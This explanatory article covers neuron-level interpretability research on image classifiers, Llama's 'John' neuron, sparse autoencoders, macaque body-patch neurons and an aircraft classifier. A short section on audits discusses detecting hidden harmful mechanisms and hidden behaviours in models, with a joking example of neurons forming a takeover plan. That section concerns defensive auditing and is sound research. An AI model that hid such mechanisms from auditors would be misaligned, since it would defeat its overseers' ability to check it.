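where p is the activation of the shared neuron. On a picture of a cat, with p and whiskers at 1 and chrome at 0, the cat unit is at 1 and the car unit at 0. On a picture of a car, with p and chrome at 1, it is the other way round. If an analyst sets p to zero, both units are at 0 on both pictures, and the network can't tell them apart. The shared neuron had the same value on the cat and on the car, yet the network needed it to distinguish them.

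Hyperdimensional quotes Cammarata describing neurons in similar terms. He used to think of them as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now thinks of them as controlling what passes through to the rest of the network. In the example, p lets whiskers count towards "cat" and chrome count towards "car".

It is not known whether 4e:55 works like this. Ablating the neuron on many pictures of cats and cars could answer the question, but neither *Zoom In* nor the press accounts of the new essay report such a measurement. Ablation might barely change the gap between the cat and car logits, because some of the layer's hundreds of other neurons probably carry similar information.

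Sharing can also make some mistakes easier to cause. If someone pastes a shiny patch with a chrome value of 1.5 onto the cat picture, the car unit rises to 1.5 and overtakes the cat unit. The cat's face already supplied the V, so the patch only had to add the shine. On a picture of an orange, where p is zero, the same patch would bring the car unit to just 0.5, and an orange unit at 1 would still win. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, which presents a way to map the combinations of neurons that pictures activate, warns that reusing a feature between two classes can lead to "strange bugs". People used these maps to design image changes that exploited overloaded feature detectors, and some of the changes fooled the classifier up to 93% of the time.

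## The language-model neuron that adds "John" to two unrelated facts

A language model is also a classifier. Its input is text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and its classes are the tokens that could come next. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 classes, compared with 1,000 in InceptionV1. The last layer computes a logit for every token, and the same formula used for images turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For the text "The author of the fourth Gospel is", the correct label is "John".

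Texts about very different things can have the same label, just as images of produce and of a storefront can both be labelled "grocery store". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of 32 (L28 n2760) adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel.

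Cammarata explained the cat-and-car neuron by finding a V shape in both kinds of picture. Password cracking and scripture don't obviously share anything like the V, but the correct next word in both prompts is "John".

### From an activation to a word

For each token in the text, the model stores a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds a × w, where a is its activation, which depends on the text, and w is a fixed vector.

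In Llama, a neuron computes two numbers from the stream. The first passes through a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative values close to zero, so it works as a gate. The activation is the function's output multiplied by the second number, which can have either sign. When its gate is open, L28 n2760 has only negative activations, so it adds a positive multiple of −w, the direction that favours "John".

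As an illustration, suppose the gate's value is 2.86 and the second number is −2, which gives an activation of −5.72. Suppose also that each unit of w lowers the "John" logit by 0.5. The neuron then raises that logit by 2.86, which makes "John" about 17 times as likely as before relative to any token whose logit w doesn't change.

This calculation leaves out the layers between the neuron and the logits, which may change the vector's effect. Shone and Dunlap therefore interpreted output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique from Anthropic. According to thezvi's *No Space Like J-Space*, the lens computes how changes to the residual stream at a given layer affect the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many different contexts. An analyst can use it to find the words that a neuron's vector makes more likely.

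The lens relies on an average, which can be wrong about a particular text, so its results need checking. Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by ablating neurons (switching them off) and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They moved the outputs to see whether a vector keeps its meaning elsewhere in the model, and found that it roughly does across most layers.

L28 n2760 adds "John", but the answer may not depend on this neuron. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If "John" led the next-best token by 6 points in the made-up example, switching off this neuron would still leave "John" 3.14 points ahead.

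### Similar inputs and identical outputs

Two inputs can share a feature because they are alike or because they need the same output. An analyst who looks only at what activates a neuron can easily miss the second reason. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides automatically generated descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its description of when L28 n2760 activates does not mention "John".

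One could separate the two reasons by keeping the subject fixed and changing the answer. If L28 n2760 responds to questions about Gospels, it should activate about as strongly when the answer is Mark. If it responds by adding "John", it should stay inactive for Mark and activate for a question about Lennon's first name. The two published facts show that the neuron adds "John" in both settings, but not whether it does so for every John.

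They also don't show what activates the neuron. Earlier layers may have already put a common "John" signal into the stream, which the neuron then strengthens. Or the neuron may have two separate triggers, one for the password cracker and one for the Gospel, that lead to the same output. The effect on the logits would be identical, so an analyst would have to trace the neurons that feed into L28 n2760 to find out which is right.

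Input similarity can also mislead, because two texts may share a word but not its meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, studied neurons that respond to both a financial bank and a river bank. Analysts might think these neurons compress two unrelated concepts, when they are only responding to the word "bank".

Ait Hou and Hwa used 407 ambiguous words to compare neuron activations for sentence pairs that shared a word, a meaning, both, or neither. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar when the pairs shared only the word than when they shared only the meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. This gap is small in absolute terms, but it is 45% of the gap between the most similar kind of pair (sharing both) and the least similar (sharing neither).

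In GPT-2, an older language model, this figure fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, so the word's form mattered less later on. This fits the idea that early neurons respond to what is in the text and later ones increasingly to what the model will do with it, though the study measured only the response to the text. L28 n2760 is in a late layer, and the word its two cases share, "John", is in the answer.

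Whether a neuron counts as having one meaning can depend on whether it is judged by its inputs or its outputs. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in current use, including whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role, and notes that a unit can meet one criterion but not another. Based on the two facts, L28 n2760 plays a single causal role but does not fire on a coherent set of inputs.

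### How often one neuron adds two concepts

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and an evangelist isn't one of these cases, because it adds only one thing each time. The result is therefore compatible with the older observation that many neurons activate on unrelated inputs.

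The words "at once" exclude a neuron that has two roles but never both at the same time. For example, a neuron with both positive and negative activations can add w in one text, favouring one concept, and −w in another, favouring an unrelated one. The figure also depends on what counts as unrelated. A contribution with no matching word is harder to judge with a tool that translates vectors into words.

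A large language model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token. If the 1% rate applied to 286,000 of them, about 2,900 would be adding two unrelated concepts.

### Grouping a neuron's firings by circuit

In an audit of language models in his October essay, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activations. About another 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. He called the audit preliminary and warned that the percentages change with the threshold for counting weak activations.

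An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but thezvi objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that the 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, and that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. Chance could shift that result by about 4 percentage points either way, and a stricter or looser definition of "one meaning" could shift it much further.

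The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 10. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and tried to rely less on whether texts look related. Cammarata is a co-author, and the work comes from his employer, Goodfire.

For a given neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and how its output affects later neurons. They then clustered these small circuits into groups called modes. Two texts on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more causal importance than the others. The rest had only a few important modes.

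If this method were applied to L28 n2760, the later part of the neuron's circuit should look similar for both facts, because the result is "John" each time. The earlier part might differ, with hacking neurons in one case and religious ones in the other. The clustering could then produce one mode or two, depending on how much weight it gave to each part.

A neuron's dominant mode can make a rare one easy to miss. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare Tornado mode. The two words end in the same letters, and Colorado has tornadoes, so the combination may not be arbitrary. It could be one of the related offshoots that Cammarata's idea of recursive generalization predicts. An analyst who labelled the neuron "Colorado" would still be wrong about it whenever the rare mode was active.

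### Removing weak activations and predicting strong ones

Tigges and colleagues also measured how much the weaker activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many small blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

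Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. If the loss started at 2, a rise of 2.9% would bring it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%.

The same average rise could occur if 99 out of 100 predictions stayed unchanged and, in the remaining one, the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 330. The result shows that weak activations do little for most predictions, but a few predictions might depend heavily on them.

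inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the ablation left one expert untouched, the shared expert that processes every token. Once the shared expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together allowed a smaller share, 12%, for the same rise in loss. The activity is still sparse by this measure, though less so than the original figure suggests.

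Next, Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which a second model used to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text makes this a fairly easy test. The description "American places" could separate passages about Colorado from most random passages, though it would do badly at separating them from passages about Utah. The test also barely penalizes a description for missing a rare kind of passage that activates the neuron. If 2 of 100 activating passages were about tornadoes, and the test also included 100 random passages, a description that missed the tornadoes would lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

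The researchers' other two tests were more demanding. In one, using the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token reversed 73% of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron. In the other, the descriptions helped a model write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These texts are the language counterpart of feature visualizations and can also miss a second thing that activates the neuron.

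### More neurons for larger models

Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning they represent more than one thing. Other critics asked whether the results extend beyond one model and the texts used to test it.

inneratom-ai, posting on the forum LessWrong, tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest also had 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The other three families of ordinary models, without experts, showed the same pattern.

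| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This means that an explanation of one prediction has more parts in a larger model. It doesn't contradict the claim that single neurons are easy to describe, since each neuron could still be clear even if there are more of them.

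In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. This test did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

The choice of texts could also matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron might have one mode in ordinary prose and another in these texts. Safety researchers care particularly about unusual inputs, because problems that appear in ordinary text are easier to find without looking inside the model.

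### Why a partial reading is not enough for trust

Nanda's worry about missing part of what a neuron does would apply even if most descriptions were accurate. He raised it in response to Cammarata's essay, before the November studies. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron that recognizes pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Both descriptions would be correct, but they wouldn't reveal what the combination does.

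Checking combinations of neurons is much harder than checking neurons individually. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for one token form about 41 billion pairs, before counting groups of three or more. Most pairs probably do nothing of interest together. Tracing circuits, as Tigges and colleagues did, narrows the search to neurons that affect one another, but circuits traced on a sample of texts can omit a connection that matters only on other texts.

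This makes it hard for an audit to show that a model has no harmful mechanism. The auditor would need to know that the unexamined neurons, weak activations and rare modes contain nothing harmful, whereas showing that a harmful mechanism exists requires finding one and demonstrating its effect. If a neuron has a dangerous mode in 1 of every 10,000 firings, an auditor who reads 500 randomly chosen firings has about a 95% chance of missing it.

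The same problem affects image classifiers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared two ways of explaining AlexNet, an early network trained on ImageNet. One used neurons, and the other used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. According to the paper, the neuron-based explanations were less complete and less interpretable because AlexNet's representations are spread over many neurons. Newer networks may be easier to interpret, as Cammarata argues, but researchers would have to measure completeness there too.

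A partial reading can still be useful. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text in open models. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Both uses can work even if no one understands the rest of the network, but failing to find hidden behaviour this way doesn't show that a model has none.

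## Why pictures of objects excite neurons selective for bodies

For the cat-and-car neuron and the "John" neuron, researchers started with one neuron and collected inputs that activate it. An analyst can also start with two pictures that activate the same neuron and work out what they have in common. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, did this for neurons in macaque monkeys' brains that respond mainly to bodies but also to some pictures of objects.

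### Neurons that respond to parts of bodies

Brain scans of macaques show several regions, called body patches, that are more active when the animal sees bodies than when it sees objects. Two lie along the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the side of the brain, one in the middle and the other further forward. In *More than the face*, a review of this research, Vogels explains that a patch's preference for bodies is an average over neurons that differ widely. A single neuron responds to some bodies but not others, and may also respond to faces or objects.

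In *Stimulus features coded by single neurons of a macaque body category selective patch*, Popivanov, Schyns and Vogels (2016) showed pictures through soft-edged holes in random positions and recorded which positions went with strong responses, a technique called Bubbles. According to Vogels, neurons in the middle patch responded to limbs, curved boundaries and parts of the torso, but rarely to whole bodies. A pair of pliers excited one neuron because of one of the pliers' "legs". In *Shape Selectivity of Middle Superior Temporal Sulcus Body Patch Neurons*, Kalfas, Kumar and Vogels (2017) repeatedly modified shapes according to each neuron's responses. People rated 40% of the shapes that produced the strongest responses as animal-like, but for many neurons the shape that produced the strongest response didn't look like a body.

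### Finding the features that two pictures share

To explain many neurons' responses to particular objects, Lappe and colleagues first built a model of each neuron. They ran pictures of bodies through ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and took the activations from one of its late layers. Each model's predicted response is a weighted sum of these activations, like a logit. Training fitted the weights to the neuron's recorded responses to bodies, with a penalty that kept most weights close to zero.

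Next, Lappe and colleagues took a picture of an object that excited the neuron and searched for a similar picture of a body. To compare the features' contributions to the predicted response, they multiplied each activation by its weight before computing cosine similarity, which otherwise ignores the weights.

Suppose a made-up neuron has weights of 2 for a long thin part and 1 each for a rounded end, fur and gloss. A picture of pliers produces activations of (3, 2, 0, 3) for these features, and a picture of a monkey with an outstretched arm produces (3, 3, 2, 0). The contributions are (6, 2, 0, 3) for the pliers and (6, 3, 2, 0) for the monkey, so the predicted response to each picture is 11. As vectors, both lists of contributions have length 7. To find how much each feature adds to the similarity, the analyst multiplies its two contributions and divides by 7 × 7 = 49.

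| Feature | Contribution, pliers | Contribution, monkey | Product | Shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long thin part | 6 | 6 | 36 | 0.73 |
| Rounded end | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Fur | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gloss | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 42 | 0.86 |

The long thin part accounts for most of the similarity. Gloss contributes 3 to the response to the pliers, more than the rounded end does, but it adds nothing to the similarity because the monkey isn't glossy.

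The last step locates these features in the pictures. For each feature, the method maps how sensitive the feature's activation is to each pixel, smooths the map and scales it to length 1. It then multiplies each map by its feature's shared weight and adds the maps together. This produces one heatmap for each picture. In the example, the heatmaps would mostly show the handle of the pliers and the monkey's arm. An ordinary gradient map of the pliers would also include gloss, with half the weight of the long thin part.

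The scaling also makes the heatmaps faint when two pictures have little in common. Each feature's map has length 1, so the length of the combined map can't exceed the sum of the shared weights, which is the similarity. If the only available picture of a body activated nothing but the fur feature, its similarity to the pliers would be zero and both heatmaps would be blank.

However, the method doesn't distinguish features that raise the response from features that lower it. If a feature contributed −4 in both pictures, the product would be +16, and the heatmaps would highlight it as a shared feature even though it lowered the neuron's response. This is probably a minor problem for pictures that excite a neuron strongly, since positive contributions must outweigh negative ones. Still, an analyst should check the sign of each contribution before saying that a highlighted part excites the neuron.

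### What the recordings showed

The recordings came from two monkeys. Each electrode channel picked up signals from several neurons near its tip, so the "neurons" in the paper are small groups of neurons. A channel could respond to both an arm and a pair of pliers because one of its neurons responds to arms and another to pliers. Nearby neurons in this part of the brain tend to have similar preferences, which makes this explanation less likely, but the recordings can't rule it out.

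The monkeys first saw 475 pictures of a computer-generated macaque in various poses. Most objects barely excite neurons in the body patches, so Lappe and colleagues used the models to choose which of 6,857 objects to show. For each channel they picked the objects with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and the object most similar to the body that excited the channel most. They used the same method to choose from 2,068 additional pictures of bodies of many species. They then used the responses to confirm that each channel responded more strongly to bodies than to objects.

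The models learned only from pictures of the macaque, yet they also predicted responses to objects. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses to objects was positive and statistically significant in 93.7% of the channels in the middle patch and 95.3% of those in the forward patch. Lappe and colleagues give these percentages without the total number of channels. These correlations are the best evidence in the paper that bodies and objects excite these neurons through some of the same features. If the neurons used unrelated features for bodies and objects, a model trained only on bodies should have failed to predict responses to objects.

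A significant correlation can still be weak. The published heatmaps come from channels where the correlation for objects was above 0.4, and at 0.4 the predictions account for only 16% of the variation in responses. Choosing objects with extreme predictions may also have produced higher correlations than a random set of objects would have.

Most of the highlighted features were body parts, including limbs, tails, heads and torsos, which agrees with the Bubbles results. Long objects often matched arms and shoulders. Some channels responded to stubby objects, although earlier research had described body neurons as preferring spiky ones, and the matching pictures showed the macaque crouching with its limbs tucked in. The same object could also excite two channels for different reasons, as when the highlighted part matched a leg for one channel and a torso for another.

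For some objects that excited a channel strongly, the method found no features shared with any of the bodies that excited it most. The heatmaps for these objects were faint, which revealed failures that a method that always highlighted something would have hidden. Lappe and colleagues suggest that the neurons may respond to something absent from the macaque pictures, or that the model may not capture everything that excites them.

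Selection made the matches that did appear look stronger. For each channel, Lappe and colleagues took the five objects and fifteen bodies that excited it most and displayed the most similar of the 75 possible pairs. They also chose channels to illustrate a wide range of features. With so many candidates, some pairs would look alike by chance, as in the dead salmon problem. The weakly exciting objects provide a partial control, because their heatmaps were faint. A stronger control would shuffle each model's weights among the features, repeat the search, and ask people how convincing each match looked without telling them which pairs were real.

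### Explaining the model and explaining the neuron

The heatmaps show which parts of two pictures drive the model's prediction. They explain the neuron's responses only if the neuron responds to the same features as the model. In pictures of a macaque, for example, an outstretched arm comes with a gap between the arm and the torso. A neuron might respond to the gap while the model relies on the arm, and the model would still predict the neuron's responses to the macaque well. Testing on objects helps, because many objects have a long thin part but no such gap. However, weak correlations still allow such differences between the neuron and the model.

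A good fit to bodies also doesn't settle whether the neurons use the features that the network relies on. In *Predictive Features in Deep Neural Network Models of Macaque Body Patch Selectivity*, a conference abstract on the same two patches, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) reported average correlations of 0.94 for the middle patch and 0.8 for the forward one, after correcting for noise in the recordings, but they left that question for later work.

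The type of model also limits which responses can be explained. Raman, Bognár and colleagues (2025), in *Keypoint-based modeling reveals fine-grained body pose tuning in superior temporal sulcus neurons*, modeled responses in these patches from the positions of points on a monkey's body. Such a model can show which body parts matter in a given pose, but it can't explain a response to pliers, because pliers don't have those points.

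Lappe and colleagues tried their method on six artificial neurons built from ResNet-50's features to prefer airplanes, lamps, chairs, bodies, pots or plants. The weights were exact, so a mismatch between model and neuron could not cause errors. The heatmaps marked features common in the preferred category, though the researchers judged this by eye. They also replaced the plain gradient with another attribution method and got almost identical heatmaps. Neither check shows that a highlighted part excites a real neuron. The researchers suggest testing this by showing the monkeys only the highlighted fragments and recording the responses.

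With an image classifier, an analyst can skip the model, because the network's own weights are available. For neuron 4e:55, one could compare the preceding layer's contributions for a cat's face with those for the front of a car. The similarity should be high if the neuron detects a V shape and close to zero if it responds to cats and cars through unrelated features. The similarity for two cats and for a cat and a random picture would serve as baselines.

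Even if we knew why pliers excite a neuron, we wouldn't know how the brain uses the response. Vogels points out that researchers can identify some objects from activity in a body patch, but other regions may use only the information about bodies. Experiments that change the activity and measure the animal's behaviour could test this, just as ablating a feature tests whether it affects a classifier's label.

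### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Parallel backpropagation traces features back to pixels. Many analysts take a shortcut and assume that a feature was activated by whatever is at the place in the picture where it is most active. This often works in convolutional networks, because a unit at one position mainly receives information from the surrounding part of the picture. It can fail badly in a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each one. Its attention layers let every token receive information from every other token, so the token for a patch of floor can carry information about a face on the far side of the picture.

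Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this problem in CLIP's image encoder. They trained an SAE on each layer and found a feature they called "Despair". In one picture, the feature was most active on a patch of background floor, but they traced this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

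A feature can be active in a place that contributes no evidence for it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the pills and the face each supply 4 units of evidence and the floor supplies 0. The floor's token takes half its information from the pills and half from the face, so it receives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. The tokens for the pills and the face each take three quarters of their information from themselves and a quarter from the floor, so each receives 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. If the feature's activation is ReLU(evidence − 3), it is 1 on the floor and 0 everywhere else. Without the face, the floor's token would receive only 2, and the feature would not be active anywhere.

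Han and colleagues call their method Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). It computes a feature's effective receptive field, which is a map of how much each patch contributed to the feature's activation. For feature k in picture I, the map gives every patch p a score

A(p | zₖ, I),

where zₖ is the feature's activation and A is an attribution. The researchers mainly used an attribution method that starts with the activation and divides it among the inputs that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the patches. The method follows the attention connections on the way, so in the example it would credit the pills and the face, and give the floor nothing.

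They tested these maps by adding patches to a blank picture in order of attribution score and measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. They then repeated the test in order of how active the feature was on each patch. In the example, the activation order would start with the floor, which restores nothing, while the attribution order would start with the pills and the face and restore the activation after two patches. Across the layers of CLIP, the attribution order restored the activation faster. It did slightly better even for features that were active on the patches that caused their activation.

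The test compares two orders, so it shows that attribution is the better guide to the evidence, but not that every patch with a high score matters. The network may also behave oddly on a nearly blank picture, as it may after ablation. The researchers later moderated their wording. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) changed the name to Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, described the evidence as "attributional" and called the insertion test a proxy for whether the patches are sufficient.

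The difference matters for features that need several things at once. Han and colleagues describe a "roaring face" feature that requires both eyes and a nose, though an analyst might have thought an open mouth was enough. A map that is bright on the eyes and nose fits equally well with a feature that responds to either one. To tell these apart, one would have to show the eyes alone, the nose alone and both together, and remove the mouth from a roaring face. The paper doesn't report such a test for this feature.

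Misleading locations were uncommon in most of the network. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found few before layer 9. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, though with only 100 features, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 22%. The researchers also acknowledge that their judgments were subjective.

One of these features, which Kim, Han and Kwak call "Three", is in layer 22 and responds to pictures that look very different. The highlighted evidence was three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. These pictures share no shape, colour or texture that would explain the response, and an analyst who had only heatmaps would still be looking for one. The name is a hypothesis based on a few pictures, but it is easy to test with pictures of two dogs, four dogs and the digit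 4.

### What a good answer must contain

Suppose an analyst says that a pair of pliers and a monkey with an outstretched arm share a long thin part. The analyst should first name the unit and give its activation on both pictures and on typical pictures, because two pictures can share one feature and differ in thousands of others. The analyst should then list what contributed to each activation, including contributions that only one picture has. In the made-up example, gloss supplied 3 of the 11 points for the pliers, so the long thin part only partly explains why the pliers excite the neuron.

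The analyst also has to trace the activation back to the parts of each picture that seem to cause it, then test those parts on the unit itself. Hiding the handle of the pliers and the monkey's arm should lower both activations, and a long thin shape on a plain background should raise the unit's activation. If the unit responds only when two parts appear together, the test has to vary them separately. The same procedure should find much less in common between randomly chosen pictures, and it must be able to show that two pictures share nothing that matters to the unit.

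## Sparse features in an aircraft classifier

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come from a second network that an analyst trains, whereas the neurons that responded to cats, pliers and "John" existed before anyone studied them. The analyst therefore has to show what the SAE features respond to and that the classifier depends on them. Sharma (2026) tried to do both in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Blurring the part of a picture where a feature was most active often damaged the prediction, but removing the feature itself had almost no effect.

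The classifier was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Sharma trained it further on FGVC-Aircraft, a collection of 10,000 photographs, to sort aircraft into 70 families such as the Boeing 737. It labelled 92.2% of the test photographs correctly.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Sharma took the activations from the end of the last convolutional stage, just before the network averages over positions. This layer has a 7 × 7 grid with 768 activations at each position, so each picture gives 49 vectors, each corresponding roughly to one patch of the picture. Sharma subtracted the average training vector from each of them, so the SAE represents how a patch differs from the average.

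An SAE has an encoder, which computes feature activations z from a vector x, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from those activations:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The W's are weights and the b's are constants. In this study z had 8,192 entries, one per feature, which is more than ten for every neuron. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the feature's activation sets how much of that direction the decoder adds.

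Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

loss = mean squared error between x̂ and x + 0.01 × mean(|z|).

The error term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions of x. The other term penalizes activation, which pushes most features towards zero on any one patch.

In a made-up example, a layer has two neurons and its SAE has three features. The feature directions are (1, 0) for windows, (0, 1) for landing gear and (0.6, 0.8) for struts. One patch has the vector (2.2, 1.6). The encoder's weights are (1, −0.75) for windows, (−1, 1) for landing gear and (0, 1.25) for struts, and all constants are zero. The weighted sums are 1, −0.6 and 2, and ReLU replaces −0.6 with 0. The decoder then computes 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), so the two active features reproduce the vector exactly.

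Windows at 2.2 and landing gear at 1.6 would also reproduce the vector exactly. But those activations add up to 3.8 instead of 3, so the loss would be about 0.0127 instead of 0.01, and training would favour windows and struts. The loss has no term for the labels or for how the classifier uses the vector.

Sharma's SAE reproduced 99.78% of the variation in the test activations. Sharma doesn't report how many features were active on a typical patch, so the SAE may have achieved some of that accuracy by using more features. The SAE could also have lowered its penalty without using fewer features, because doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving every activation leaves x̂ unchanged and cuts the penalty in half. SAE designers often prevent this by fixing the directions' length at 1, but Sharma doesn't mention doing so.

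### Features shared by many aircraft and features tied to one

To find out what each feature responds to, Sharma collected the 50 test patches that activated it most. Sharma then ranked the features by average activation on those patches, inspected the top 100, and chose eight that were easy to interpret and covered different parts of an aircraft.

Some of the eight features had top patches from more than one aircraft family. One responded mainly to flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism. Its most common family, the Airbus A330, supplied only 36% of its top patches. Another responded to passenger windows on commercial airliners, with 78% of its patches from the Boeing 737. Three other features each had top patches from only one family. They responded to rear landing gear on the Boeing 737, a rear landing-gear strut on the Dash 8, and the area around the wing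 and engines on the Boeing 747.

These names are approximate. The 737 landing-gear feature also fired around the engines, and the fairing feature fired on various stretches of fuselage. Sharma calls the features polysemantic and describes some as combinations of a part and its surroundings. The SAE also had one feature for windows on airliners and another for windows on business jets, so neither corresponds to what a person would call a window.

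"Exclusive to one family" describes only a feature's top 50 patches, so a feature that also fired at half strength on every other aircraft's landing gear would look just as exclusive. Many of the top patches also probably came from the same few photographs. For the biplane-strut feature, 49 of the top 50 patches showed the DH-82, but the test set had only about 1,000 pictures, or about 14 per family on average.

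Similar classes often share more SAE features than dissimilar ones. *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports an overlap of about 0.38 between bowls and plates, 0.39 between beavers and squirrels, and almost none between unrelated classes. *SALVE* (2025) reports class-specific features in two other image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

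### Blurring a region and removing a feature

Sharma blurred the top 50 patches for each of the eight features, one patch at a time. This lowered the correct class's logit by 0.478 on average, compared with 0.080 for a random patch of the same picture. Blurring the whole 3 × 3 neighbourhood around each patch lowered it by 4.503, compared with 1.074 around a random patch. Blurring these neighbourhoods changed the predicted label in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random ones.

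Sharma takes the much larger drop from the 3 × 3 blur as a sign that the evidence extends beyond a single patch. The feature's activation fits this, since it fell about five times as much when the neighbouring patches were blurred too. But a 3 × 3 neighbourhood can cover 18% of the picture, and blurring nine times the area would probably have a larger effect anywhere in the image. The effect on the logit was about six times that of random blurring for a single patch, but only about four times for the 3 × 3 blur. Random patches of the aircraft would be a stricter comparison, because some of the random patches used show only sky.

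Sharma also removed individual features by encoding the activations with the SAE, setting one feature to zero, decoding the result and running the rest of the classifier. Sharma compared the output with that from an intact reconstruction, so that the SAE's reconstruction errors would not be counted as effects of the feature. Removing a feature at its most active position lowered the correct logit by only 0.007, partly because the network next averages over 49 positions. Removing it everywhere lowered the logit by 0.098. None of the tests changed the predicted label.

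The table shows both tests for each feature. The margin is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit of any other class.

| Main pattern | Most common family in top patches | Logit drop, 3 × 3 region blurred | Logit drop, feature removed everywhere | Margin drop, feature removed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings | Airbus A330, 36% | 5.846 | 0.012 | 0.000 |
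| Cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1, 78% | 4.765 | 0.081 | 0.033 |
| Windows on airliners | Boeing 737, 78% | 3.925 | 0.074 | 0.016 |
| Windows on business jets | Gulfstream, 90% | 4.221 | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| Struts between biplane wings | DH-82, 98% | 2.691 | 0.121 | 0.186 |
| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737, 100% | 4.303 | 0.073 | 0.114 |
| Rear landing-gear strut | Dash 8, 100% | 5.644 | 0.151 | 0.160 |
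| Wing and engine area | Boeing 747, 100% | 4.629 | 0.237 | 0.352 |

Blurring the fairing feature's region caused the largest drop of the eight and changed 54% of the labels, but removing the feature itself had the smallest effect. From the blurring test alone, it would have looked like the most important feature.

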